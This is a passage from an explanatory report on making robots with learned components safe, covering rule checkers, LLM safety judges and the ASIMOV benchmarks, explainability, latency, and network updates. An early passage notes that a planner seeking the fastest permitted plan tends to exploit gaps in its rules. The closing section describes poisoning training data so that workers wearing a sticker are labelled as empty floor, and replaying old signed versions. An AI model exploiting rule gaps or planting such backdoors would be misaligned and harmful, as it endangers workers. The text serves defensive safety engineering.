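| 3. The solvent bottle may be open only while the iron is at 60 °C or below | G(bottle open → iron at most 60 °C) |
| 4. The arm stands still while a person is in the cell | G(person inside → arm still) |
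| 5. The robot returns the iron within 30 seconds of taking it | G(iron taken → F≤30 iron in stand) |

The planner proposes to solder a joint first and clean the board afterwards. The plan checker goes through the steps:

| Step | Predicted situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take the iron from its stand | Iron at 350 °C, nobody in the cell | Allowed |
| Solder the joint | Iron in the gripper for 15 seconds | Allowed |
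| Return the iron | Iron back after 20 seconds | Allowed |
| Pick up the solvent bottle | Code matches the job order | Allowed |
| Open the bottle and clean the board | Iron still at 340 °C | Rejected under rule 3 |

The checker rejects the whole plan before the arm moves and reports the step, the rule and the predicted temperature. The planner could add a wait to let the iron cool. If the room is at 25 °C and the difference between the iron's temperature and the room's shrinks by a factor of e every three minutes, cooling from 340 to 60 °C takes 3 × ln(315/35), or about 6.6 minutes.

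The planner could also clean the board first, close the bottle and then heat the iron. This plan satisfies all five rules, but the iron may touch a board that is still wet with solvent. The rules have a gap, because they cover open bottles but not wet boards. A planner that searches for the fastest permitted plan is likely to choose one that falls into such a gap, because waiting for the board to dry would make the plan slower. Engineers can add a rule about drying, but they can't prove that the list is then complete, because it covers only the hazards that the risk assessment found.

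Rules can also conflict. If a person walks in while the robot is holding the iron, rule 4 requires the arm to stand still and rule 5 requires it to return the iron within 30 seconds. After 30 seconds, the robot has to break one of them. A program can search for such conflicts by checking that the rules permit at least one action for every combination of facts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, but 40 give more than a trillion, which is a good reason to keep rule sets small. The engineers then decide in advance which rule takes priority. Fiazza and Fiorini demand this for surgical robots in *Design for Interpretability*, where they want certifiers to verify that people can know in advance which behaviour the robot will fall back on in any error condition.

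Wrong inputs are harder to find by reading the rules. Suppose a worker refills the solvent bottle from the wrong canister. The code on the bottle still matches the job order, so rule 1 allows the robot to pick it up. Every rule has worked correctly, and the records show no violation. The same thing happens if a camera network mistakes a knife for a screwdriver and passes the wrong name to a rule about knives. Engineers can reduce this risk by measuring the important facts directly, for example with a temperature sensor in the iron or a switch that identifies the tool on the arm. For the solvent, they may have to control how people refill the bottle.

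### Hazards that distance and force limits miss

A force limit is a poor guide to the danger of a sharp tool, because pressure also depends on contact area. If an arm presses with 50 newtons through a pad of 500 square millimetres, the pressure is 0.1 newtons per square millimetre. The same force through a blade edge of 1 square millimetre produces 50 newtons per square millimetre, which is 500 times as high. A pressure limit accounts for this difference only if the integrator has measured the tool the robot is holding.

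Hot solder can injure someone after the robot has stopped. A drop that falls from a height of 0.8 metres lands 0.4 seconds later, even if the arm stops as soon as the drop leaves the iron. A wrong chemical can injure someone without the robot touching them. The supervisor has to prevent these injuries earlier, by controlling what the robot picks up and where the robot carries it.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) lists types of limit that a robot may have to obey, including load, reach, temperature, electrical safety, sterility and warning symbols such as those on corrosive substances. Some of these are easy to write as rules but hard to apply with a camera. The robot may have to infer from steam that a part is hot, or from frost that it is cold.

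Engineers can write precise rules for a cell with one solvent and two tools, but they could not write every rule needed for a robot that handles thousands of objects. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use the term "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints of this kind, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. They propose writing the rules in ordinary language and having a language model apply them.

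### Language models as judges

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind call such a set of written rules a constitution. The judge receives the constitution, a camera image, a description of the situation and a proposed instruction, and determines whether the instruction violates a rule. In one example, the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rejected an instruction to leave a kitchen unattended with the stove on. It identified fire as the hazard, cited the relevant rule and proposed turning the stove off first.

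To test such judges, the researchers built a benchmark called ASIMOV from images of homes and offices and from hospital injury reports. They also had models generate constitutions from this material and then amend the rules. Amending one constitution raised the judge's agreement with human judgements from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The best result was 84.3 per cent, higher than with human-written constitutions or none. Some of the remaining disagreements may have little to do with safety, because people were rating whether an instruction was desirable, which is broader and more subjective than whether it would injure someone.

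The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, tested more specific skills. Jindal and colleagues ran it on the large models of September 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1:

| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3 per cent correct on average for the three large models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | The same scenarios | 74 per cent correct for the best model |
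| Find the last moment to prevent an injury | 287 generated videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second in 56 per cent |
| Point only to objects the robot may handle | 164 generated images | Models violated the stated limit in 38.6 to 75 per cent |

The models did best on written scenarios, the task furthest from controlling a robot. They could usually name the danger in these, but they were much worse when they had to apply a limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" to a picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last safe moment were also off by an average of 0.75 seconds, during which a person walks 1.2 metres. That is about the whole separation distance of the example robot in the previous section, and it does not include how far the person walks while the model is answering.

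These results are a year old, and developers have released several generations of models since. Violations of physical limits may be fairly easy to reduce. After further training on only 200 pictures with worked answers, a Gemini robotics model violated the limits less often than any other model tested. But the test has only 164 pictures, so chance could shift a violation rate of 38.6 per cent by seven or eight percentage points either way.

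Google released a newer reasoning model for robots in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear. It also reports that the model located key moments in videos with an average error of 0.96 seconds, which is long for a protective stop. ASIMOV-2.0 used a different test, so the figures do not show whether timing has improved.

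A third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out on the same day. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. These tasks are closer to a supervisor's work than naming injuries is. However, *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, argues that passing the benchmark does not certify a whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that older tests of rule-following and yes-or-no answers do not adequately show whether a model understands the hazards around it. Its own benchmark has 1,092 tasks about single moments and 540 that follow a situation over time.

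### Why such a judge is a black box

The model that judges by a constitution is a black box, even though the constitution itself is readable. An inspector can read the rule "address potential hazards, particularly those involving fire" and still not know whether the model will apply it to a hot iron beside a wet board. A new version of the model could also decide differently under the same rules.

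The reason a model prints for its action is just another output. ASIMOV-2.0 includes a picture of a climbing rope with a smoking, glowing section, and the rule that the robot must not touch anything hot from friction. The task was to point to objects that the robot may touch. Before the extra training, the model correctly wrote that the glowing section was hot and that the robot must avoid it, but then pointed to it. Its written reasoning shows that it had misread the task as a request to find forbidden objects. This text would be very helpful to an engineer looking for the fault, but a supervisor that checked only whether the text sounded sensible about the hot rope might have let the robot touch it.

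The model card in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits using its robotics models for safety-critical work. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered design in which the model reasons about hazards and separate low-level systems handle tasks such as collision avoidance.

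A language model can still be useful as an additional judge if it can only refuse plans, just as a learned detector can be useful if it can only slow the robot further. Wrong refusals could considerably reduce the robot's availability. Suppose a judge catches 80 per cent of dangerous plans and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of safe ones. If one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, the judge refuses about 50 safe plans for every dangerous one the planner proposes, and operators may soon override it habitually.

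### Explanations for perception

A saliency map shows which parts of an image most affected a network's output. One method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Another covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the network's score drops. If the map for a person detector highlights only a worker's reflective vest, engineers have good reason to test the detector on workers without vests.

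Shapley values divide a network's score among the features that produced it. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a feature i among n features, the Shapley value is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the network's score when only those features are present. The formula gives the average amount by which feature i raises the score, over all possible orders of adding the features.

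Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.1 when a worker's head and legs are both covered, 0.3 when only the head is visible, 0.5 when only the legs are visible and 0.9 when both are visible. Uncovering the head raises the score by 0.2 if it is uncovered first and by 0.4 if it is uncovered second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. The value for the legs is the average of 0.4 and 0.6, or 0.5. The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

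An exact calculation for an image divided into 20 regions needs more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample. They must also replace each removed region with something else, such as a grey patch. A network may react oddly to an image of a worker whose legs are covered by grey patches, and the explanation then describes its behaviour on images that a factory camera would not record.

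Shapley values are easy to calculate exactly in some small networks. Experts build a self-enforcing network by filling in a table of how strongly each feature counts towards each result, and the network's weights are these entries multiplied by constants. Each feature adds a separate term to the score, and this term is its Shapley value. A published example uses 44 requirements to sort software for machines into SIL 1, 2 or 3 or "unsuitable". It rated a rule-based controller as SIL 3 and a deep-learning system without explanations as unsuitable. For a deep-learning system with some explanation features, one of its two scoring methods gave SIL 1 and the other gave "unsuitable".

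The explanations in this example match the calculation, but the ratings they explain follow largely from the experts' own judgements. The experts had entered zero for deep learning in the SIL 3 column and had given explainability twice the weight of most general requirements. An assessor can see from the explanation why the software received its rating, but cannot tell whether the rating is right.

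An explanation is faithful if it matches how the system actually produces its output. To test a saliency map, engineers can cover the highlighted region and then an unrelated region of the same size. If covering the highlighted region lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.30, and covering the other lowers it only to 0.90, the highlighted region mattered. Adebayo and colleagues used a harsher test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), replacing a network's learned weights with random ones. Some popular methods still produced much the same maps. Those maps mostly traced the outlines in the image and showed little about what the network had learned.

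### Explanations for planning

To explain a planner, engineers can train a surrogate tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that imitates the planner's choices. They record what the planner does in thousands of situations and fit the tree to the results. People read the tree to understand the planner, which still controls the robot. A tree that agrees with the planner in 98 per cent of situations misdescribes it in the other 2 per cent, which may include the rare situations that matter most for safety.

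*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios* (Iucci, 2021) summarises the behaviour of a simulated warehouse robot in sentences. Software trained by reinforcement learning adjusted the robot's speed by choosing one of 12 factors, ranging from a complete stop to a 40 per cent increase. Iucci grouped the recorded situations by the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle, found the software's most frequent choice in each group, and used a program to turn the results into text.

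The summary exposed a serious fault in a briefly trained version, which would speed up when it was already moving fast and an obstacle was dangerously close. The percentages for this situation are consistent with a sample of only 33 choices, 15 of which were to speed up, but this was enough to show that something was wrong. Another method split the robot's reward into five parts, such as progress towards the goal and distance from obstacles, so that developers could see which part had favoured a particular choice.

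For the fully trained robot, the program printed the sentence "I will stop if the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone." This zone extended to 0.295 metres from the robot. In Iucci's records, the robot chose to stop in only 38 to 57 per cent of cases with an obstacle in the zone, depending on its speed. Across all 9,019 such cases, it chose to stop in 46 per cent and to speed up in 15 per cent. The fully trained robot may have behaved better, because the records also cover its training, although Iucci left out its random trial actions. The sentence correctly describes the robot's most frequent choice, but an assessor who read it as a rule would badly overestimate the robot's safety.

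Jafarian, Zare and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Interpretable AI for Concurrent Collision Detection in Industrial Robot Manipulators*, avoid this mismatch by using the extracted rules themselves to predict collisions. They placed a simulated UR5, a common six-joint arm, in 300,000 random positions and recorded whether it hit anything. They used half of these positions to train a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. They then reduced the forest to 23 rules and discarded it. One rule predicts a collision if the second joint is below −90 degrees and the third is above 45 degrees.

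The rules fit on a page and checked the other 150,000 positions in 0.61 seconds, about 23,000 times as fast as a physics simulator. The simulator checked only about ten positions a second, but Jafarian and colleagues acknowledge that they had not optimised it, so a well-tuned collision checker would narrow the gap.

The rules' accuracy is less impressive. With settings that catch most collisions, their precision was about 0.67, meaning one warning in three was false. About half the test positions were collisions, so if the rules caught nearly all of these, they must also have flagged about half of the free positions. False alarms mainly limit the planner's choice of paths, but the rules also missed collisions, especially where the arm passes close to an obstacle. Such misses are expected, because 150,000 positions spread over six joints correspond to a grid with only about seven values per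 joint. For a joint that turns through 360 degrees, neighbouring values would be about 50 degrees apart. Jafarian and colleagues therefore recommend using the rules only as a quick filter and checking the chosen path in a physics simulator before the robot moves.

Readable rules at least let a reader spot such weaknesses quickly. According to the paper, a safety engineer can confirm the rule about the second and third joints because the angles it covers bring the upper arm into an obstacle behind the robot. But the rule leaves out the first joint, which turns the whole arm on its base. Unless there are obstacles all around, the same two angles should be harmless when the arm faces another way, so the rule probably causes many false alarms.

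### Records of the supervisor's decisions

A supervisor with fixed rules needs no separate explanation technique, because the rule it applied is the explanation. It does need an event log that records, for each decision, the time, the proposed action, the sensor readings and their age, the version of the rules, the rule that applied and the command sent to the motors. An inspector can feed the recorded readings into the same version of the rules and check whether it produces the same command. If it does not, the log is incomplete or the program is faulty.

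Fiazza and Fiorini want surgical robots to keep logs from which investigators can reconstruct every decision, what the robot told its users, and when. What users were told matters in a factory too. If a worker entered a cell because a screen showed that the iron was cold, the log has to include what the screen showed.

Storage limits how much data a factory can keep. A supervisor that records 200 bytes 100 times a second produces about 1.7 gigabytes a day, which is easy to store. A camera that records 30 images a second at one megabyte each produces 2.6 terabytes a day. A factory might therefore keep only the images from a few seconds around each intervention. But when a network misses a person, the supervisor may not intervene, and the system would then delete the images an investigator needs. Keeping a random sample of other images, or images triggered by a second sensor, would preserve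 some of these images.

### The dispute over explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of relying on black boxes with separate explanations. An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. If it matches only in most cases, users don't know when it is wrong. Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful quantities rather than raw pixels. Following Rudin, Jafarian and colleagues argue that earlier learned collision detectors only replaced one black box with another. Fiazza and Fiorini take a similar position on surgical robots, though they would allow black boxes as temporary aids during development.

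Defenders of explanations reply that an unfaithful explanation can still lead engineers to a fault. Iucci's summary left out more than half of what the trained robot did near obstacles, but the same method revealed that an earlier version was dangerous. The written reasoning of the model that pointed to the glowing rope exposed its fault. In both cases, engineers can confirm the fault by looking at what the system did, so the explanation doesn't have to be accurate in general. Also, no short list of rules can find people in camera images, so refusing to use black boxes would mean giving up learned vision.

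Making a model interpretable can reduce its accuracy even on six joint angles, the kind of data where Rudin expects interpretable models to do well. The random forest separated free positions from collisions almost perfectly, but reducing it to 23 rules lost much of that accuracy. A different interpretable model might have done better, so this result does not refute Rudin. For a fixed cell with known dimensions, engineers can also calculate collisions from geometry without a learned model.

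Rudin's argument applies fully to the supervisor, because the safety claim depends on its decisions and its rules can be short. The case for imperfect explanations is stronger for the learned planner, where developers want to find as many faults as they can and the supervisor limits the harm from those they miss. Neither approach is enough if a camera network performs the safety function itself, because nobody can replace it with readable rules and a saliency map does not show how often the network misses people.

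There is little evidence that explanations help people who work with robots. Iucci says that explanations build trust but did not test this with users, and Jafarian and colleagues leave a study with safety engineers to future work. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), a study outside robotics, Bansal and colleagues tested people who answered questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made the participants more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

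This effect could be dangerous even if it leads to more correct decisions overall. Suppose a robot asks an operator to approve 1,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe, and explanations raise the operator's approval rate from 80 to 90 per cent for safe and unsafe actions alike. The operator then approves 90 more safe actions and 10 more unsafe ones, so correct decisions rise from 740 to 820, but approved unsafe actions also rise from 80 to 90. Fiazza and Fiorini add that people can't watch a machine attentively for hours and often come to trust the output they should be checking. They recommend that the machine alert people at particular moments and prompt them to look for themselves, which is probably safer than asking them to judge its reasons.

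An assessor can accept an explanation as proof of a fault if someone can reproduce the fault. One image in which a detector misses a worker without a vest is enough. Sensible explanations are much weaker evidence that a system's decisions are well founded. If an assessor examines 200 randomly chosen decisions and finds a good reason for each, up to 1.5 per cent of all decisions could still be badly founded, at 95 per cent confidence, even if every explanation is faithful. The supervisor's rules can be tested more thoroughly. If they have ten yes-or-no inputs, a program can check all 1,024 combinations and prove that the rules never permit an open solvent bottle beside an iron that the sensor reports as hot. The assessor still needs separate evidence that the sensor is right.

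## Fast control on the robot and slow learning in the cloud

A supervisor protects people only if its command reaches the motors in time, so engineers sort a robot's software by how quickly each part has to respond. Each part runs as a loop that reads data, computes a result and acts on it. A delay of a few milliseconds in motor control makes the arm shake, while a two-second delay in task planning only makes it wait.

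| Loop | Typical time for one round | Usual place |
|---|---|---|
| Motor control | 1 millisecond or less | The robot's controller |
| Safety check | A few milliseconds | The safety controller in the cell |
| Learned action | 40 to 330 milliseconds | The robot's computer, a factory server or the cloud |
| Task planning | Seconds | A factory server or the cloud |
| Retraining | Hours to weeks | The cloud |

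A distant data centre is a sensible place for retraining, which needs powerful computers, because the robot can keep working with its old network in the meantime. Choosing where to compute the learned action is harder. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) explains that a model with billions of parameters needs more computing power than a robot can easily carry, but handling objects requires quick responses. A server in the factory is a compromise, because it is reached over a short cable that the factory owns.

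### Why the average delay is not enough

When a robot's arm moves, the camera image it is responding to is older than the model's computing time. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports the average delay at each stage on one robot. An image reached the computer about 50 milliseconds after the camera took it, the model took 62 milliseconds, and the arm took another 15 to follow the command. The arm was therefore responding to a scene about 127 milliseconds old, about twice the model's computing time.

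Running a model in the cloud adds the time data takes to travel to the data centre and back. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that needs new commands every 100 milliseconds. The model takes 70 to 80 milliseconds, and transferring the images locally takes another 6 to 18 with ROS, a widely used set of robot software. If both steps take their longest, 2 milliseconds remain for the network. Reading the cameras through their makers' own software instead of ROS leaves at least 17 milliseconds.

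These are typical values, but a safety claim must be based on the worst case, and Nesti and colleagues explain why that is hard to establish for neural networks. Graphics processors and deep-learning software are fast on average, but networks running on the same processor compete for its memory, so some results arrive late. Measurements can easily miss these delays. Nesti and colleagues timed 10,000 exchanges with a network, one every 4 milliseconds, which covers only 40 seconds of operation. If one message in 1,000 is late, there is a 99 per cent chance that the ten measurements in ISO 13855's procedure will include no late messages.

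An integrator who moved the detection of people to the cloud would have to choose between needless stops and a much larger separation distance. Suppose the robot with the 1.19-metre separation distance receives 100 messages a second confirming that the area is clear, and stops if no message arrives within a time limit. A limit of 100 milliseconds adds 0.26 metres to the separation distance, but if one message in a million takes longer, the robot stops needlessly about every 2.8 hours. A two-second limit avoids most of these stops but adds 5.2 metres. Without a limit, the robot would keep moving after someone unplugged the cable. The sensor, the decision and the stop therefore belong in the cell, on equipment with a known maximum delay.

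### A lost connection, step by step

A robot that gets its commands from the cloud also needs a safe response to a lost connection even when nobody is near, because it may be holding a heavy part or reaching into a machine. In this example, an arm carries a part at 1 m/s, and the part slips if the arm brakes harder than 2 m/s². The cloud model turns each camera image into a chunk, a list of 25 commands that lasts 500 milliseconds. A new chunk normally arrives every 200 milliseconds and replaces the rest of the old one. A timer on the robot, called a watchdog, restarts with every valid chunk and triggers the supervisor if it reaches 300 milliseconds.

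| Time since the last image | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The camera takes the image |
| 250 ms | The chunk arrives, the watchdog restarts and the arm begins the first command |
| 260 ms | A network switch fails |
| 450 ms | The next chunk does not arrive, and the arm continues with the old one |
| 550 ms | The watchdog runs out, and the supervisor discards the last 10 commands and starts the backup controller |
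| 1,050 ms | The arm stands still with its gripper closed |

The arm travels 0.54 metres after the switch fails. For more than half of that distance, it follows stale commands, which no longer fit the scene. Someone walking past could move 0.88 metres between the last image and the watchdog's timeout. The scanner and safety controller, neither of which uses the connection, therefore have to protect people throughout.

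Standing still with the gripper closed is a safe state for this part. An arm with a hot tool would first have to withdraw the tool along a path stored on the robot.

When the connection returns, old messages that other equipment has held back may arrive all at once, with commands for a position the arm has left. To recognise them, the robot can send a number with every image and require the same number on the chunk that comes back. It then calculates the chunk's age with its own clock and rejects anything too old. The camera has to assign the numbers. Otherwise, if it froze and kept delivering one picture, the cloud would keep returning new chunks, and each would restart the watchdog.

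### Robot models with a slow half and a fast half

The simplest way to use a slow model is to make the robot wait for it. *vla.cpp* (2026) describes a test in which a factory-type arm carried out 25 commands in 1.25 seconds and then waited for the next 25. Across four computing set-ups, the wait ranged from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds, and the average rate fell from 17.7 commands a second with the shortest wait to 5 with the longest. Even with the shortest wait, the arm acted on a single image for 1.25 seconds, long enough for a person to walk two metres.

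In a two-speed model, a large network interprets the scene and the instruction, while a smaller one produces motor commands at a much higher rate, without waiting for the large one to finish. Developers often call the large network System 2 and the small one System 1, after the slow and fast modes of human thinking. Rates are in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

| Model | Slow half | Fast half |
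|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics (2025) | In the cloud, under 160 milliseconds per answer | On the robot, 50 commands a second |
| Helix (2025) | On the robot, 7 billion parameters, 7 to 9 Hz | On the robot, 80 million parameters, 200 Hz |
| Helix 02 (2026) | No published rate | 200 Hz, plus a balance network at 1,000 Hz |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2 billion parameters | Chunks of commands, 25 a second for the whole model |

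Google DeepMind's first design sends commands to the motors much faster than it can react to new information. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), about 250 milliseconds pass between an image and the resulting chunk of commands. The chunk contains enough commands to send the motors one every 20 milliseconds, which keeps the arm moving smoothly but doesn't shorten the delay in responding to anything new.

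The company has since developed versions for both the robot and the cloud. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, from July 2026, runs entirely on the robot, and Parada recommends it for places without a reliable connection. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), describes its results as competitive with larger models on familiar tasks but limited on unfamiliar ones. In November, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced a more capable successor to the larger model. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, states that this model runs on cloud servers and that the connection delays its commands. Humanoids using it assembled car components at Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96 per cent success rate. For now, a factory that wants the company's most capable model also has to plan for lost connections.

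In the first Helix, which the robot maker Figure built for humanoids, System 1 and System 2 each have their own graphics processor. Figure's *Helix* explains that System 2 writes a list of numbers representing the intended behaviour into shared memory. System 1 combines the latest list with newer camera images, and it uses each list for 22 to 29 rounds before the next one is ready. During training, Figure fed the two systems data from slightly different times to match the delay on the real robot, so the network learned to work with a particular delay. If an overheated processor slows System 2, the robot may behave differently even though its weights are unchanged. An integrator should monitor this delay as closely as the age of a network message.

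Helix 02 adds a third network, System 0, which controls balance and contact. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that this network has 10 million parameters and replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure trained it in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. The change removes code that an inspector could have read, though it may well improve the robot's movement. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rate for its main demonstration, a four-minute kitchen task, and didn't report how many attempts it took.

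NVIDIA's GR00T models are openly available. NVIDIA describes version N1.7 as a vision-language model followed by a diffusion transformer, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into motor commands. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* reports that, with its weights compressed, the whole model takes 39.9 milliseconds on a computer small enough for a robot, compared with 125 before. The lower end of the range for learned actions comes from this figure. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) lists eight other models at 100 to 330 milliseconds, but most of its figures come from earlier papers, so the computers may differ.

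The fast half of such a model is as much a black box as the slow half. Figure writes that System 0 executes every motion "smoothly, safely, and stably", but gives no performance level or dangerous failure rate. A network that runs 1,000 times a second can send a wrong command within a millisecond. System 0 is much smaller than a vision-language-action model, but it has over 2,000 times as many parameters as the largest controllers in the 2026 verification competition's control problems. Google DeepMind's model card recommends adding safety mechanisms designed for the particular robot. Those mechanisms have to provide the safety function, however fast the network is.

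### Keeping the loops apart

The clearest way to separate the safety controller from the learned component is to give the safety controller its own computer, with its own processor, memory and power supply. Only the safety controller can release the brakes, and it keeps running if the learned component's computer crashes or overheats. Nesti and colleagues point out that separate computers add size, weight and power consumption, which matters more on a mobile robot than in a fixed cell.

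A hypervisor, like the one in their pendulum and rover tests, lets both kinds of program share a chip. It has to divide memory as well as processor time, because a neural network moves large amounts of data through memory, and a supervisor waiting for the same memory could miss its deadline even if its own program is correct. Their hypervisor reserves part of the fast memory and part of the data traffic for the safety programs. The two sides still share a power supply and a circuit board. NVIDIA's Halos platform reduces this overlap by giving its safety processor a separate power supply and clock.

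Safety equipment also has to exchange messages, often over the same cables as other traffic. Safety-rated communication adds a sender's identity, a sequence number, a checksum and a time limit to every message. The receiver can then detect messages that are damaged, repeated, out of order, late or from the wrong device, and it stops the robot if the fault persists. These checks don't reduce network delays. Designers usually allow the communication 1 per cent of the safety function's permitted failure rate, which for PL d means one undetected dangerous error in 100 million hours.

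The slow loop must be able to influence the robot, or it would be useless, but only within limits that it can't change:

| Subject | What the slow loop may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Ask for less than the limit | Raise the limit |
| Stopping | Request a stop | Cancel a protective stop |
| Position | Choose a target in the permitted area | Move the edges of the area |
| Held part | Report an expected weight | Overwrite the weight that the arm measures |

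The last row is easy to overlook, but the supervisor may use the weight to calculate braking distance, so a cloud program that reports 2 kilograms instead of 10 could weaken the supervisor without changing its code. Restarting needs the same care as stopping. A reasoning model like the one Hansen and Xu describe should be free to request a stop, but the safety controller should decide when the robot can restart.

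A lower speed is not always safer either. An arm that moves a heated nozzle slowly along a plastic part may melt the plastic. For that process, the supervisor needs a minimum speed as well as a maximum, or a rule that lifts the nozzle before the arm slows down.

### One update from data to rollback

A factory has 100 bin-picking robots that often drop a new, shiny bracket, and the developer wants to retrain the network. The robots first collect images of failed grips and of a random sample of successful grips, so that the new training data doesn't consist only of difficult cases. People label the images and remove any that show workers who have not agreed to the use of their images.

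The developer then trains the network in the cloud and records which data, program and settings produced it. Training can be short. Parada reports that Google DeepMind can adapt its on-device model to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. According to the model card, more data raised the success rate from 24.4 to 75.6 per cent on one such robot, but from 6.7 to only 53.3 per cent on another. Testing may therefore take much longer than training, and managers will be tempted to shorten the tests.

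If the developer compresses the weights to fit the robot's computer, as Jetson AI Lab did with GR00T in a tutorial, the tests have to use the compressed version. The tutorial reports no measurable loss in task success, but the smallest loss a test can detect depends on the number of trials. With 100 trials of each version and a success rate near 95 per cent, a difference of up to about six percentage points could be due to chance.

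Regression tests check whether the new network can still do what the old one could. On 1,000 recorded situations, the old network might fail 40 times and the new one 30. If the old network handled 10 of those 30 situations correctly, engineers should look at each of the 10. In one of them, the new network might grip a part by its sharp edge.

The developer must not use results on the final test to choose the network. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes how Figure evaluated Helix 2.5. The company fixed the scoring rules in advance, tested one unchanged version per task in 30 unfamiliar homes, and counted every human intervention for safety as a failure. The model succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts, against 9 per cent for a version without the general training. The procedure makes this success rate credible, but it is far too low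 for a production line.

After the regression tests, the new network runs in shadow mode. It receives live camera images on ten robots, and a program records its commands without sending them to the motors. Engineers can compare its grips with those of the old network and count how often the supervisor would have rejected the new network's next command. Shadow mode is a good test of how the network finds parts but a poor test of long movements, because once the two networks choose different movements, the later images show the results of the old network's choice. Two weeks on ten robots, each running 80 hours a week, also provide only about 1,600 hours of data, while a test-based claim for PL d would need 3 million.

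In a staged release, the new network controls one robot, then 10, then all 100. The developer sets the conditions for stopping the release before it begins. If the supervisor normally intervenes twice an hour, engineers would expect about 20 interventions in the first ten hours. Chance would rarely produce 35, so the developer should stop the release if that many occur, even without an accident.

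A rollback returns the robots to the old network. Each robot stores a tested copy locally and switches to it while standing still with an empty gripper. The robot must also restore the camera settings and thresholds used with that network. If a technician has fitted new grippers since, the old network no longer matches the robot, and it is safer to stop using learned grips until engineers have tested the old network with the new grippers.

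### Which evidence survives an update

A learned component with new weights is a new component, although much of the safety evidence may concern other equipment. Whether the update is also a "substantial modification" in law is a separate question.

| Evidence | After the weights change |
|---|---|
| Failure-free hours with the old network | Expires |
| Proofs about the network and explanations of its decisions | Expire |
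| Measured computing time | Expires if the size, compression or computer has changed |
| Availability | Expires, because the supervisor may intervene more or less often |
| The supervisor's program tests and hardware ratings | Survive |
| Stopping times and distances | Survive within the measured speeds, loads and reaches |
| Contact measurements | Survive for the same tools, parts and arm positions |

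The evidence in the last three rows remains valid because none of it depends on the network behaving correctly. Nesti and colleagues cite work from 1998 that similarly used the Simplex architecture to update control software while the system was running.

Even this surviving evidence may support only a weaker claim after the network is updated. Suppose the supervisor fails to correct one unsafe command in 10,000. If the old network sends one unsafe command every 100 hours, one gets through every million hours on average. If the new network sends one every 10 hours, one gets through every 100,000 hours, even though the supervisor is unchanged. The developer should therefore state the highest rate of unsafe commands for which the safety claim holds, and check during the staged release that the new network stays within it.

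Changing both the network and the supervisor in the same update removes this advantage. If interventions then fall by half, engineers can't tell whether the network has improved or the supervisor has become less sensitive.

### Faults and attacks that reach a whole fleet

Learning from many robots reveals rare problems sooner. A fault that appears once in 10,000 hours might take more than two years to appear on one robot. Across 1,000 robots running at the same time, it should appear within about 10 hours, and one correction can then protect all of them.

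The same connection can spread a fault. If each of 1,000 robots had its own network, with a 1 per cent chance of a serious hidden fault, about 10 would be faulty. If they all share one network, there is a 99 per cent chance that none has the fault and a 1 per cent chance that all of them do. The expected number is the same, but a car maker can keep working with 10 robots switched off and may not be able to with all 1,000 off. Releasing a new network in stages, across sites with different lamps and parts, lowers this risk. Waiting several days between stages also helps, because some conditions, such as low sun on a clear morning, do not occur on every shift.

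An attacker could also use the update system. The usual protection is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The robot checks the signature and refuses any altered file. But a signature doesn't prevent the developer from signing a bad network. Someone who can add pictures to the training data could label workers wearing a certain sticker as empty floor, and the network would pass the regression tests if none of the test images contained the sticker. An attacker might also send an old version with a known fault, which still has a valid signature. The robot should therefore accept a rollback only to versions on a current list of allowed versions.

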